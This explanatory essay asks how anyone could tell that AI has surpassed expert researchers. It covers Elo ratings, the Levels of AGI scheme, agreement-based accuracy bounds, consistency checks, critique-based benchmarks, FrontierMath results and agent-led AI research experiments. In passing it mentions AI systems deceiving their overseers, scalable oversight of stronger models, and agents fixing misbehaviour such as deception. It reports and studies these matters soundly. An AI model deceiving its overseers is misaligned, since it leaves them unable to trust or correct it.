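# What superhuman performance means without an objective score, and how to tell whether AI has surpassed expert researchers

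## What "superhuman" means, and why research is hard to score

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than people do. Nobody disputes the label for some tasks, such as chess, where the best programs can beat the strongest living players even when running on a phone. Research is harder to score because it seldom ends in a win or a loss, and the people best able to judge it are the experts an AI system might have overtaken. Asking whether AI has surpassed expert researchers therefore also means asking whether anyone could tell.

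The word "superhuman" has no fixed meaning unless it comes with a comparator (the person or group that the AI has to beat), a task, and the conditions under which both sides work. To test the claim that an AI is "superhuman at chemistry", somebody would first have to narrow it to something like "better than the median chemist at predicting the yield of a reaction, given an hour".

### Why chess has a score

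Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* begins with the problem of measuring chess programs in 1970. Mac Hack VI, a program of that period, won some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded such programs move by move, and Manheim thinks their grades would have ranked the programs about right for decades. This method would have stopped working by the late 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and about a decade later chess programs were all better than the best human players. By then, if a grandmaster marked a program's move as a mistake, the grandmaster was probably wrong. Playing against the program would not have helped much either, since a player who loses every game cannot easily tell a slightly stronger opponent from a vastly stronger one.

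Something close to this happened with eleven test positions that Pierre Nolot collected from actual games. The answer to each was a brilliant winning move, and he chose them because the computers of the time could not solve them. They appeared on an internet newsgroup in 1994. Modern engines solve most of them almost at once, but in the ninth position Stockfish rates a different move as much stronger than Nolot's, so a program that chose Stockfish's move in 1994 would have been marked wrong.

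Games avoid the problem, because the rules decide who has won and nobody has to hold an opinion about the moves. The usual way to turn results into a scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is the actual score, E_A is the expected score and K is a constant, 10 for top players. A grandmaster who draws with a player rated 200 points lower therefore loses 2.6 points. The judge can be far weaker than the players, because even a beginner can confirm a checkmate. Engines can also play each other, so ratings can rise above the best human's.

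The chess rating scale is still only relative. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), posted for a volunteer group that tests engines, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The two lists cover different variants of chess with different sets of opponents. Neither rating can be compared directly with Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest anyone has reached in human tournaments, because Carlsen does not play in either pool. The comparison between engines and people rests on a short series of matches. In the last major one, in 2006, a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Games between engines show that they have grown stronger since.

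Chess engines now do the grading in chess. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests whether language models can find the best move in a position, as determined by the engine Stockfish. People accept Stockfish's answers because it wins games, whether or not they can follow its reasons. No AI system is trusted to grade research in that way, since most research has no opponent to beat and no rule for when the contest is over. Scientists do race one another to results, but a race measures speed on a problem already chosen, and choosing the problem is a large part of the work.

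Outside competitive games, developers often score a system against answers supplied by experts. In medical imaging, the ground truth (the real outcome) is whether the patient has cancer, and a radiologist's label is a proxy, a substitute that developers measure instead. Manheim considers a system that detects a cancer no human can see on the scan. The system is marked wrong, and nobody discovers the labeling error unless they check a year later whether the patient fell ill. Errors are even harder to discover in treatment. If an AI prescribed a drug that doctors believed was harmful, they would refuse to give it, so there would be no outcome to show that they were wrong.

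Medicine can partly avoid this problem, because a randomised trial measures whether patients recover, whatever their doctors expected. But someone must first judge the treatment promising enough to try, and that judgement is in doubt. Manheim concludes more broadly that people probably won't know when AI becomes superhuman in most areas. This is too strong where outcomes can be collected or a computer can check the answer, and Manheim exempts mathematics for that reason. The conclusion is more persuasive for expert labels and for saturated exams, which no longer separate the leaders because the best people and the best systems all get full marks.

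### What a claim has to state

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to put AI performance on a common scale. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper, whose authors were all at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, and proposes five levels of performance above "no AI".

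| Level | Performance required | Single-task examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
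| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

At levels 2 to 4, a system is compared only with people who have the skill, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This matters a lot for research, because most people aren't trained in it and any system would look superhuman next to them. In a field of 10,000 researchers, a system at the 99th percentile would still be worse than 100 people, who may well include those who set the field's direction.

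All three systems at level 5 do work that can be scored without a human judge. AlphaZero and Stockfish win games, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories can measure. The scheme is less reliable where there is no such score. Morris and colleagues put DALL-E 2 at level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their own rule requires a comparison with skilled adults.

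Other writers set the bar elsewhere. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, uses the word for systems better than most humans, or even most experts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Most of the disagreement falls between these two definitions. CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. It was superhuman compared with the average radiologist but not with the best of the four, and four radiologists are a small sample of the profession.

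A claim of superhuman performance also needs to state the range of tasks it covers. The same essay on GPT-4 reports that outside judges preferred its ideas for new companies to those of trained business students, but that it struggled to code a complex product without human help. Likewise, a system could propose better hypotheses than a biologist but design worse experiments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a result is only as general as the set of tasks it is based on, and that whoever makes the claim chooses those tasks. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks and hesitate to fix the share of them that a system must pass.

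Whether an AI outperforms people can also depend on how much time and money it gets. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which online workers average about 64%. It tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle, when a person could do one for about $5. With a limit of $5 a puzzle, o3 would not have come close to the workers' average. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a computer and the web. Its performance can depend as much on the hours and computing power it gets as on the choice of model.

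The comparison also needs to specify the conditions people work under. Morris and colleagues ask whether people should have tools, possibly including AI. They give the example of a self-driving car, which is fairly compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. Similarly, a researcher with an AI assistant is harder to outperform than the same researcher alone. Uplift is the gain in people's output or speed from using AI, and an AI system can provide a lot of it without being able to do the job by itself.

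Finally, a claim should say whether average, best or worst work counts. A question on the forum LessWrong, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, describes a program for the video game StarCraft II that beat a top player, Serral, in a best-of-five match. Other people could reliably beat the program with tactics aimed at its weaknesses. One reply observes that the failure rate is enough to know when nobody is trying to cause failures, but that where the failures lie matters against an opponent, who will steer towards them. In research, a chemist looking for a new antibiotic cares about the best suggestion in a thousand and can discard the rest, while a reviewer deciding whether a drug is safe cares about the worst mistake.

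*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (2026)* objects to measuring AI against people, on the grounds that human baselines tie tests to the tasks humans happen to do. It argues for measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. That may be good advice for developers, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether AI has surpassed researchers, or who proposes milestones for AI researchers, because both require a comparison with humans.

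### Ten excellent ideas in a thousand

To see how two of these choices interact, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 research ideas, of which 1% are excellent, and an expert produces 10, of which 20% are excellent. The AI has 10 excellent ideas and the expert has 2, but the expert has a much higher hit rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, including unreported ones.

Whether the AI or the expert did better depends on how much it costs to check each idea. Suppose an excellent idea is worth v, any other idea is worth nothing, and checking one idea costs c. Ignoring the cost of producing the ideas, the AI's 1,000 ideas are worth 10v − 1,000c and the expert's 10 are worth 2v − 10c. The AI does better when 8v is greater than 990c, which means a check costs less than about 0.8% of the value of an excellent idea.

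Suppose an excellent idea is worth $100,000. If checking each idea means running a program for $1, the AI's batch yields $999,000 after costs and the expert's yields $199,990. If it means running a $5,000 laboratory experiment, the AI's batch loses $4 million and the expert's earns $150,000. Limited capacity for checking also favors the expert. A laboratory with time for only ten checks can expect two excellent ideas from the expert and 0.1 from the AI. It would have to check 200 of the AI's ideas to expect two excellent ones.

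Suppose the check is no longer perfect, and the judges accept every excellent idea but also 5% of the poor ones. They now accept the AI's 10 excellent ideas and about 50 of its poor ones, so only one in six of its accepted ideas is excellent, compared with five in six of the expert's. The judges are equally careful with both batches, so the difference comes entirely from how rare excellent ideas were in each. This is also why a list of an AI system's successes is weak evidence of its ability unless it includes the number of attempts. If the system could rank its own ideas and offer its best twenty first, most of the expert's advantage might disappear.

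### How soon a check arrives

A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure can establish whether it was done successfully. For example, a test suite can check a piece of software, and a proof checker can check a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean that lets a computer verify every step. Such a procedure checks only what it was built to check. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

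Other work can only be scored after the event, such as when a forecast comes true or a drug candidate fails in trials. These outcomes do not depend on what experts thought beforehand, so they are valuable evidence about a system that may exceed the experts. But they arrive slowly, and by then developers may have replaced the system that made the prediction.

The remaining tasks are judgement tasks, where only informed opinion can assess success. Judges may use a rubric, which is a written list of conditions for grading the work, and researchers can measure rater reliability, which is how closely independent judges of the same work agree. Neither supplies ground truth, and judges who share a mistaken assumption can still agree closely.

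The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research along similar lines in 2025. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, was asking whether AI could take over the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and therefore whether anyone could evaluate what it produced. The essay distinguishes three sorts of domain:

- "Number-go-up" work has a crisp quantitative measure, such as how well a language model predicts text from the internet.
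- "Normal science" covers fields such as biology and physics, where people ask vaguer questions (was this a useful experiment, does the interpretation fit the other data?) but where repeated contact with experiments corrects them. Carlsmith includes mathematics, because its methods of checking are strong.
- "Conceptual research", such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, has neither experiments nor formal methods to lean on. People think about it and argue, and no answer arrives afterwards to show who was right.

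The categories describe how people can evaluate the work, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because it made predictions that others could test. Timing also affects how people can evaluate work. A claim about the distant future has a true answer, but anyone who must act on it today has to judge it without knowing that answer. Work can also change category. Some worries about AI systems deceiving their overseers rested only on argument at first, but researchers could test them by experiment once more capable systems existed.

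Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating normal science and much less so about conceptual research, because scientists have often reached consensus while philosophers and political thinkers keep disagreeing. The essay bases this on an interpretation of history and does not measure how reliable judges are in each field. It also includes exceptions in both kinds of research. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and economists often cannot run controlled experiments, while analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions.

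The three categories are probably best treated as parts of a single scale, from easy to hard to check. One project can cover most of that scale. Someone improving an AI model may end with a higher score, but along the way they had to decide which experiment to run, what an odd result meant, and whether the score was the right one to pursue. A system could be far better than people at raising the score without anyone knowing how it compared on those decisions.

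### No correct answer, or one that nobody recognises

A task can be a matter of judgement for two reasons. The first is that a correct answer exists but the judges cannot recognise it. In chess, for example, computers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the true result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, and stored these results in databases called tablebases. Some positions that people had believed drawn turned out to be wins, and one forced mate takes more than 500 moves. Before tablebases existed, an engine playing the right moves in such a position would have seemed to be moving its pieces aimlessly, and a panel of grandmasters might have agreed unanimously that it was making no progress.

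Research has the same difficulty, but it has no equivalent of the tablebase to check answers against. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new work in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if AI systems split the job into small pieces and debated the hard points in front of them. String theorists might have the same trouble assessing superhuman work in their field.

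In other cases there may be no correct answer. Two mathematicians can agree on every fact about a pair of theorems and still disagree about which is deeper. Two funding panels can accept the same forecasts for a cancer project and a malaria project but rank them differently because they care about different things. No later event would settle either dispute. In such cases, "superhuman" can mean only that a stated group of judges prefers the AI's work to that of a stated comparator, which is also the most a test can establish.

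The two difficulties call for different remedies. If an answer exists, researchers can look for a better way to find it, such as waiting longer, running a decisive experiment or checking by computer. Better measurement doesn't help when there is no answer to find, and the choice of judges then becomes part of the claim. It is often hard to tell which difficulty applies. Experts who disagree about the value of a research proposal may be making different errors about its prospects, or they may want different things from science, and either would produce low rater reliability.

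## What can be proved about a system when the right answers are unknown

When a correct answer exists but nobody can recognise it, researchers can still learn something by comparing answers. They have found three ways to do this: measuring how often people agree, looking for contradictions among a system's own answers, and having rival systems search for specific errors.

### Bounds from agreement among people

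In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) studied classification, where every item gets one label from a fixed list. Suppose three chemists label molecules as toxic or harmless. Each molecule has a correct label, which the paper calls the oracle label, but nobody observes it. Researchers can observe only how often the chemists agree with each other and how often an AI model agrees with their majority. Xu and colleagues use these rates alone to try to show that the model is right more often than a chemist picked at random.

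They begin with an upper bound on human accuracy. If two chemists give a molecule different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement rules out high accuracy. With K annotators, and P(i = j) for the share of items on which annotators i and j agree, the average annotator's accuracy is at most

U = √( (1/K²) × Σ P(i = j) )

The sum covers all K² ordered pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, for whom agreement is 1.

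This holds because two annotators drawn at random, with the same one allowed twice, agree at least as often as they are both right. If a share s of the annotators is right about an item, both draws are right with probability s². The average of s over all items is the average annotator's accuracy, and its square is at most the average of s². So the square of the average annotator's accuracy cannot exceed the average rate of agreement.

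Xu and colleagues prove the bound by assuming that each annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right, an assumption the argument above does not need. They also use an estimate that leaves out the self-pairs, which is tighter but less safe. For example, two specialists who are each right about only their own half of a set of yes/no questions would never agree, so the tighter estimate would put their accuracy at zero when it is actually 50%.

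Next comes a lower bound on the model's accuracy, which is simply the rate at which the model agrees with the majority:

L = P(model = majority) ≤ P(model = correct label)

A model that agrees with the majority label is correct only when the majority is. The bound therefore requires that, on items the majority gets wrong, the model gives the correct label at least as often as it repeats the majority's. Even random guessing meets this condition, but a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes may not.

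If L is greater than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Developers usually report L already, because most test scores measure a model's agreement with majority labels, but they tend to treat it as the model's actual accuracy.

Agreement rates measured on N items are only estimates, so Xu and colleagues add a margin t_u to the human figure and subtract a margin t_l from the model's. If L − t_l is at least √(U² + t_u), the model is better with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N·t_u²) − exp(−2N·t_l²).

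### Three chemists who share a mistake

Suppose chemists A and B agree on 80% of the molecules, A and C on 78%, and B and C on 82%. Each pair counts twice and the self-pairs add 3, so U = √((3 + 2 × 2.40)/9) = 0.931. The average chemist is right at most 93.1% of the time. A model that matches the majority on 95% of the molecules passes the test. With 10,000 molecules, the best choice of margins gives about 91% confidence in the result. With 1,000, the two error terms add up to more than 1, so the test gives no assurance.

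Now suppose a mistaken belief about toxicity is common among chemists. All three chemists are right about 70% of the molecules. On each of the other 30%, two follow the belief and are wrong, while the third is right. Which chemist dissents varies so that the agreement rates match those above. The average chemist is then right 80% of the time, and the majority 70%. A model that learned from the majority's labels and matches them on 95% of molecules passes the test, but it can be right about at most 75% of them, which is worse than the average chemist.

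The upper bound still holds here, since 80% is below 93.1%, but the lower bound fails because the model has learned the chemists' error. A model that was right about every molecule would match the majority on only 70% of them and would not pass. So when experts share an error, the test can pass a poor model that imitates them and reject one that is better than all of them.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, picking the most common color and picking the most common shape among 20 to 40 objects in an image. Ten online workers labeled 100 images for each task. On the images where the majority got the shape wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger 89.5%, so the assumption held. This was a fairly easy test, however, because the models had trained on computer-generated images with known contents, and so had probably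 never been trained on the workers' mistakes.

They then applied the bounds to published results on two language tests. The task in SST is to judge how positive a film review is, and the task in SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | Annotators per item | Upper bound U | Tighter estimate | Best model's L | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
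| SST, five labels | 3 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 | Not certified |
| SST, two labels | 3 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 62% |
| SNLI, three labels | 5 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 99.99% |

The 99.99% figure depends on the tighter estimate. With the upper bound that always holds, the same formula gives roughly 70% for SNLI and no assurance for SST. The models were also trained on human labels, and the lower bound is most doubtful for such models. The comparison is with one average annotator, not with an expert or the five annotators voting together. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few correct labels to test the assumptions wherever possible.

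All of this requires several people to label each item. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that one label per answer, from a person of unknown reliability, is generally not enough to determine accuracy without further assumptions. Disputed items also distort comparisons with experts. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when other experts disagree about the answer, an independent expert's measured score drops along with the AI system's, so the system may match the expert on those items only because neither could have scored well.

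*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to measure an AI's accuracy on questions too broad for any one annotator, using specialists who can't name the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. Suppose each question has K possible answers, and the one ruled out is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. A wrong answer from the AI then has a 1/(K − 1) chance of being the one ruled out, so the AI's accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)r, where r is the share of its answers that specialists rule out. With four options and r at 10%, accuracy is 70%. This holds only if the specialists are right about their own fields.

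### Contradictions that a novice can recognise

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, do without labels altogether. Their method uses two conditions that people can verify. P is a relation among questions, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. A system f is consistent if, for all questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

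P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so the forecast for surviving the group stage should be at least as high as the forecast for winning. If a system gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, although nobody can tell which.

Fluri and colleagues first tried this on chess, where AI was indisputably superhuman. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The rating should stay the same if someone rotates or reflects a board that has no pawns, swaps the two sides' pieces, or plays the only legal move. It should barely change after the move Leela recommends.

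Leela's ratings were mostly consistent. Rotating or reflecting the board shifted the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 random positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Swapping sides shifted it by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions from a game database. A few failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the rook move Leela recommended. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, and an algorithm designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

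Leela could still beat any human player. An inconsistency proves that a system has made an error, but not that people would do better. Fluri and colleagues did not run their checks on people, who also contradict themselves.

The language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did far worse at forecasting. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| What the forecasts had to satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
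|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) do so over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions and found that randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

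The legal tests show that the method can work even where people disagree about the correct decision. People may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks that a longer criminal record should help. Fluri and colleagues wrote clearly better and worse versions of the records of 1,560 suspects and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on each. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Another test used a model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact that carried most weight for the model reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, while rewording a random fact changed the prediction only in cases that were already close.

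Passing such checks proves very little, because correct answers must pass them, but a great many wrong answers do too. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question, for example, perfectly satisfies the rules on opposites and rewording without knowing anything about the subject.

Consistency might still be a useful sign of skill in practice. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared models' violations of consistency rules with their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. On two sets of questions, violations of a rule about conditional probability had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. They attribute part of the relationship to better models being both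 more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably improve its accuracy.

A newer experiment separates consistency from accuracy more clearly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 forecasting questions, and found that it still contradicted itself. They then compared several ways of repairing the forecasts. A language model without special training removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%. Ranking these two models by consistency would therefore have put the less accurate one first.

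### Answers that survive criticism

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct if no critic can establish a specific error in it, and calls such an answer critique-resilient. This approach relies on the fact that a specific error can be much easier to check than a whole answer. Checking a counterexample to one step of a 50-page proof may take minutes, even if no one available can confirm the whole proof. Whether an answer is critique-resilient depends on who the critics and judge are and on the limit set on the judge's effort.

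Their experiment used mathematics questions that AI models wrote for each other:

1. Model A writes a question and answers it. Model B can object that the question is ill-posed or that A's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the researchers drop the question.
2. B answers the question. If B gives up, A wins.
3. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or makes a specific criticism. A can also object that missing steps make the answer impossible to check.
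4. The two models debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and the other models in the experiment vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides.

The person rules only on the disputed claim, not the whole answer, using the evidence for that claim and the debate. In one case, B gave a formula for the size of an operator (a kind of mathematical transformation) and called it the trace norm. A objected that the formula defined the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, a different measure, and B conceded. Most of the judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted for B even though its own explanation accepted that A was right. A person who knows the two definitions can settle the dispute without reading the rest of the answer.

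Eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 areas of mathematics, giving 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model. Of these, 1,897 survived the first step. A accepted B's answer in 1,201 cases and disputed it in 618, and the AI judges unanimously upheld 566 of the criticisms. People, all with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, ruled on only 61 claims in the main experiment, including some about the questions.

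Marro and colleagues turned the results into ratings with a model closely related to Elo:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is B's strength at answering, α is how hard A's questions usually are, and δ adjusts for the particular question. The strength ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. Ratings fitted to part of the data predicted the remaining outcomes with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Replacing the human rulings with those of a single AI model, even GPT-3.5, left the ranking almost unchanged.

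These results are less impressive than they look because almost any sensible mathematics test would rank the eight models in roughly the same order, from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to the leading systems of late 2025. People judged so few claims that replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking, so the finding about weak judges is poor evidence that people could settle a dispute between systems far better than themselves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) give a further reason for caution. They derived a theoretical limit on how many trusted labels an AI judge can save when the systems it judges may be better than it is, and found that the savings in practice were smaller still.

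Shared error is a problem here too. Each of the 1,201 accepted answers counted as correct because one critic, the author of the question, had no objection. If A and B made the same mistake, nobody else looked for it. More critics, trained in different ways, would reduce this risk but not remove it. The experiment also included no human contestants, so its ratings can't be used to rank the models against mathematicians.

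Marro and colleagues find formal proof a limited alternative, partly because people could not inspect a very long proof written by an AI. That seems too pessimistic for mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the proof and people need to confirm only that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should. Their other objection, that many important tasks have no formal statement to check, is stronger.

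### What carries over to a research paper

The agreement bounds carry over least well to research papers, because a paper has no fixed list of possible labels. Researchers could apply the bounds to questions about a paper that do have right answers, such as whether a calculation is correct or whether a result will replicate. They could also use reviewers' accept-or-reject verdicts as labels, but reviewers often disagree, partly about what is worth publishing, so there may be no correct label. Even a valid certificate would cover only the AI's ability to judge papers, not whether it could write a better one.

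Consistency checks are easier to adapt. An AI reviewer should not rate a paper higher after someone inserts a serious error into it, just as a suspect should not become more likely to get bail because of an additional crime. An AI scientist's prediction for an experiment should not depend on the wording of the request. Within a paper, the percentages should match the counts, and the results should support the conclusion. Such checks can expose errors in work that nobody fully understands, but they can't distinguish an important theory from a worthless one if both are consistent.

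Criticism carries over best, since it needs no labels and resembles what referees and rival laboratories already do. A critic can point to a bug in the code, a miscalculated average or a cited study that found the opposite. But the method depends on errors that a judge can confirm from a short extract, and many of the worst errors in research can't be confirmed that way. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, but leaves out that the sickest patients dropped out of the trial. Every sentence in the paper may be accurate. A critic can suspect the problem, but a judge can't confirm it without the patient records or a new trial. Marro and colleagues limit their claims to fields where wrong answers contain errors that a judge can check, and they tested only mathematics.

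The rule against answers with missing steps could also lead judges to penalize an author when the paper is beyond them and they can't follow its argument. The rule is reasonable for a competition, where it prevents a model from winning by being obscure.

To compare AI with researchers in this way, someone would have to give the same critics papers by both, without revealing which were which. The papers would have to be on similar topics, and the critics would need to spend the same time on each. The share of each group's papers with a confirmed error would then give some evidence of who makes fewer mistakes that critics can find. It would give little evidence of who does better research, because papers that only repeated textbook results would probably have the fewest confirmed errors.

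## Tests with a fixed score

Comparing AI with experts is much simpler when the scoring is fixed in advance and both can attempt the same tasks. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts with doctorates wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, well below the experts' 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92% (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026).

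GPT-5.2 is superhuman on these questions compared with the experts who took the test. The result is weaker evidence of how it compares with the people who wrote the questions. Each writer knew the answer to their own question, so together they would score 100%. A system that is good at many subjects can beat each writer individually, but on a test with known answers it can at best tie with the whole group.

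### FrontierMath

The same limit applies to the best-known mathematics test, Epoch AI's FrontierMath. It consists of hard problems that mathematicians have already solved, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. When Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It also solved the last problem that no other model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

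Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026, so the early and late scores don't come from exactly the same problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, and the main score is based on the 41 private ones. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 correct answers.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, but it makes cheating an unlikely explanation for the rise in scores.

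Mathematicians specialise, so probably no single one could get close to 40 out of 41 in a reasonable time. In that sense GPT-6 Astra has beaten the individual expert. Tier 4 can't measure how far ahead it is. A system that solves 93% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of getting all 41 right, which is the score a system that never fails would get. The test therefore barely distinguishes between the two, and it has no harder problems that might separate them.

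### AI research with a number at the end

In much of machine learning, the score is a measurement, such as a model's accuracy or a program's running time, and nobody knows in advance how good it can get. On such tasks, an AI system can do better than everyone who has tried them.

Wen and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, gave agents a task of this kind called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model supplies, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

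PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the strong model's best possible performance, and s is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak teacher. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reached 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reached 79.4%.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. The copies shared a forum for exchanging findings and a server that scored their attempts. They worked a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

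This is a large win on a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. But the conditions were unequal. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and two people are a very small sample of the field. The agents' method greatly raised the score for one pair of small models, but The Decoder reported that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried it in the production training of a commercial model.

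In Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026, the agents' fixes did better outside the original test. Anthropic had agents try to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models and measured how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score each fix closed. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The agents' best fixes also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The human group was stronger this time, with 28 safety researchers, but each had at most eight hours. The comparison was also between the agents' best ideas, which they had reached through repeated testing, and the average human idea.

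Agents have done less well where people had already worked hard to improve the score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, started six models from the March 2026 record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains beyond noise, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

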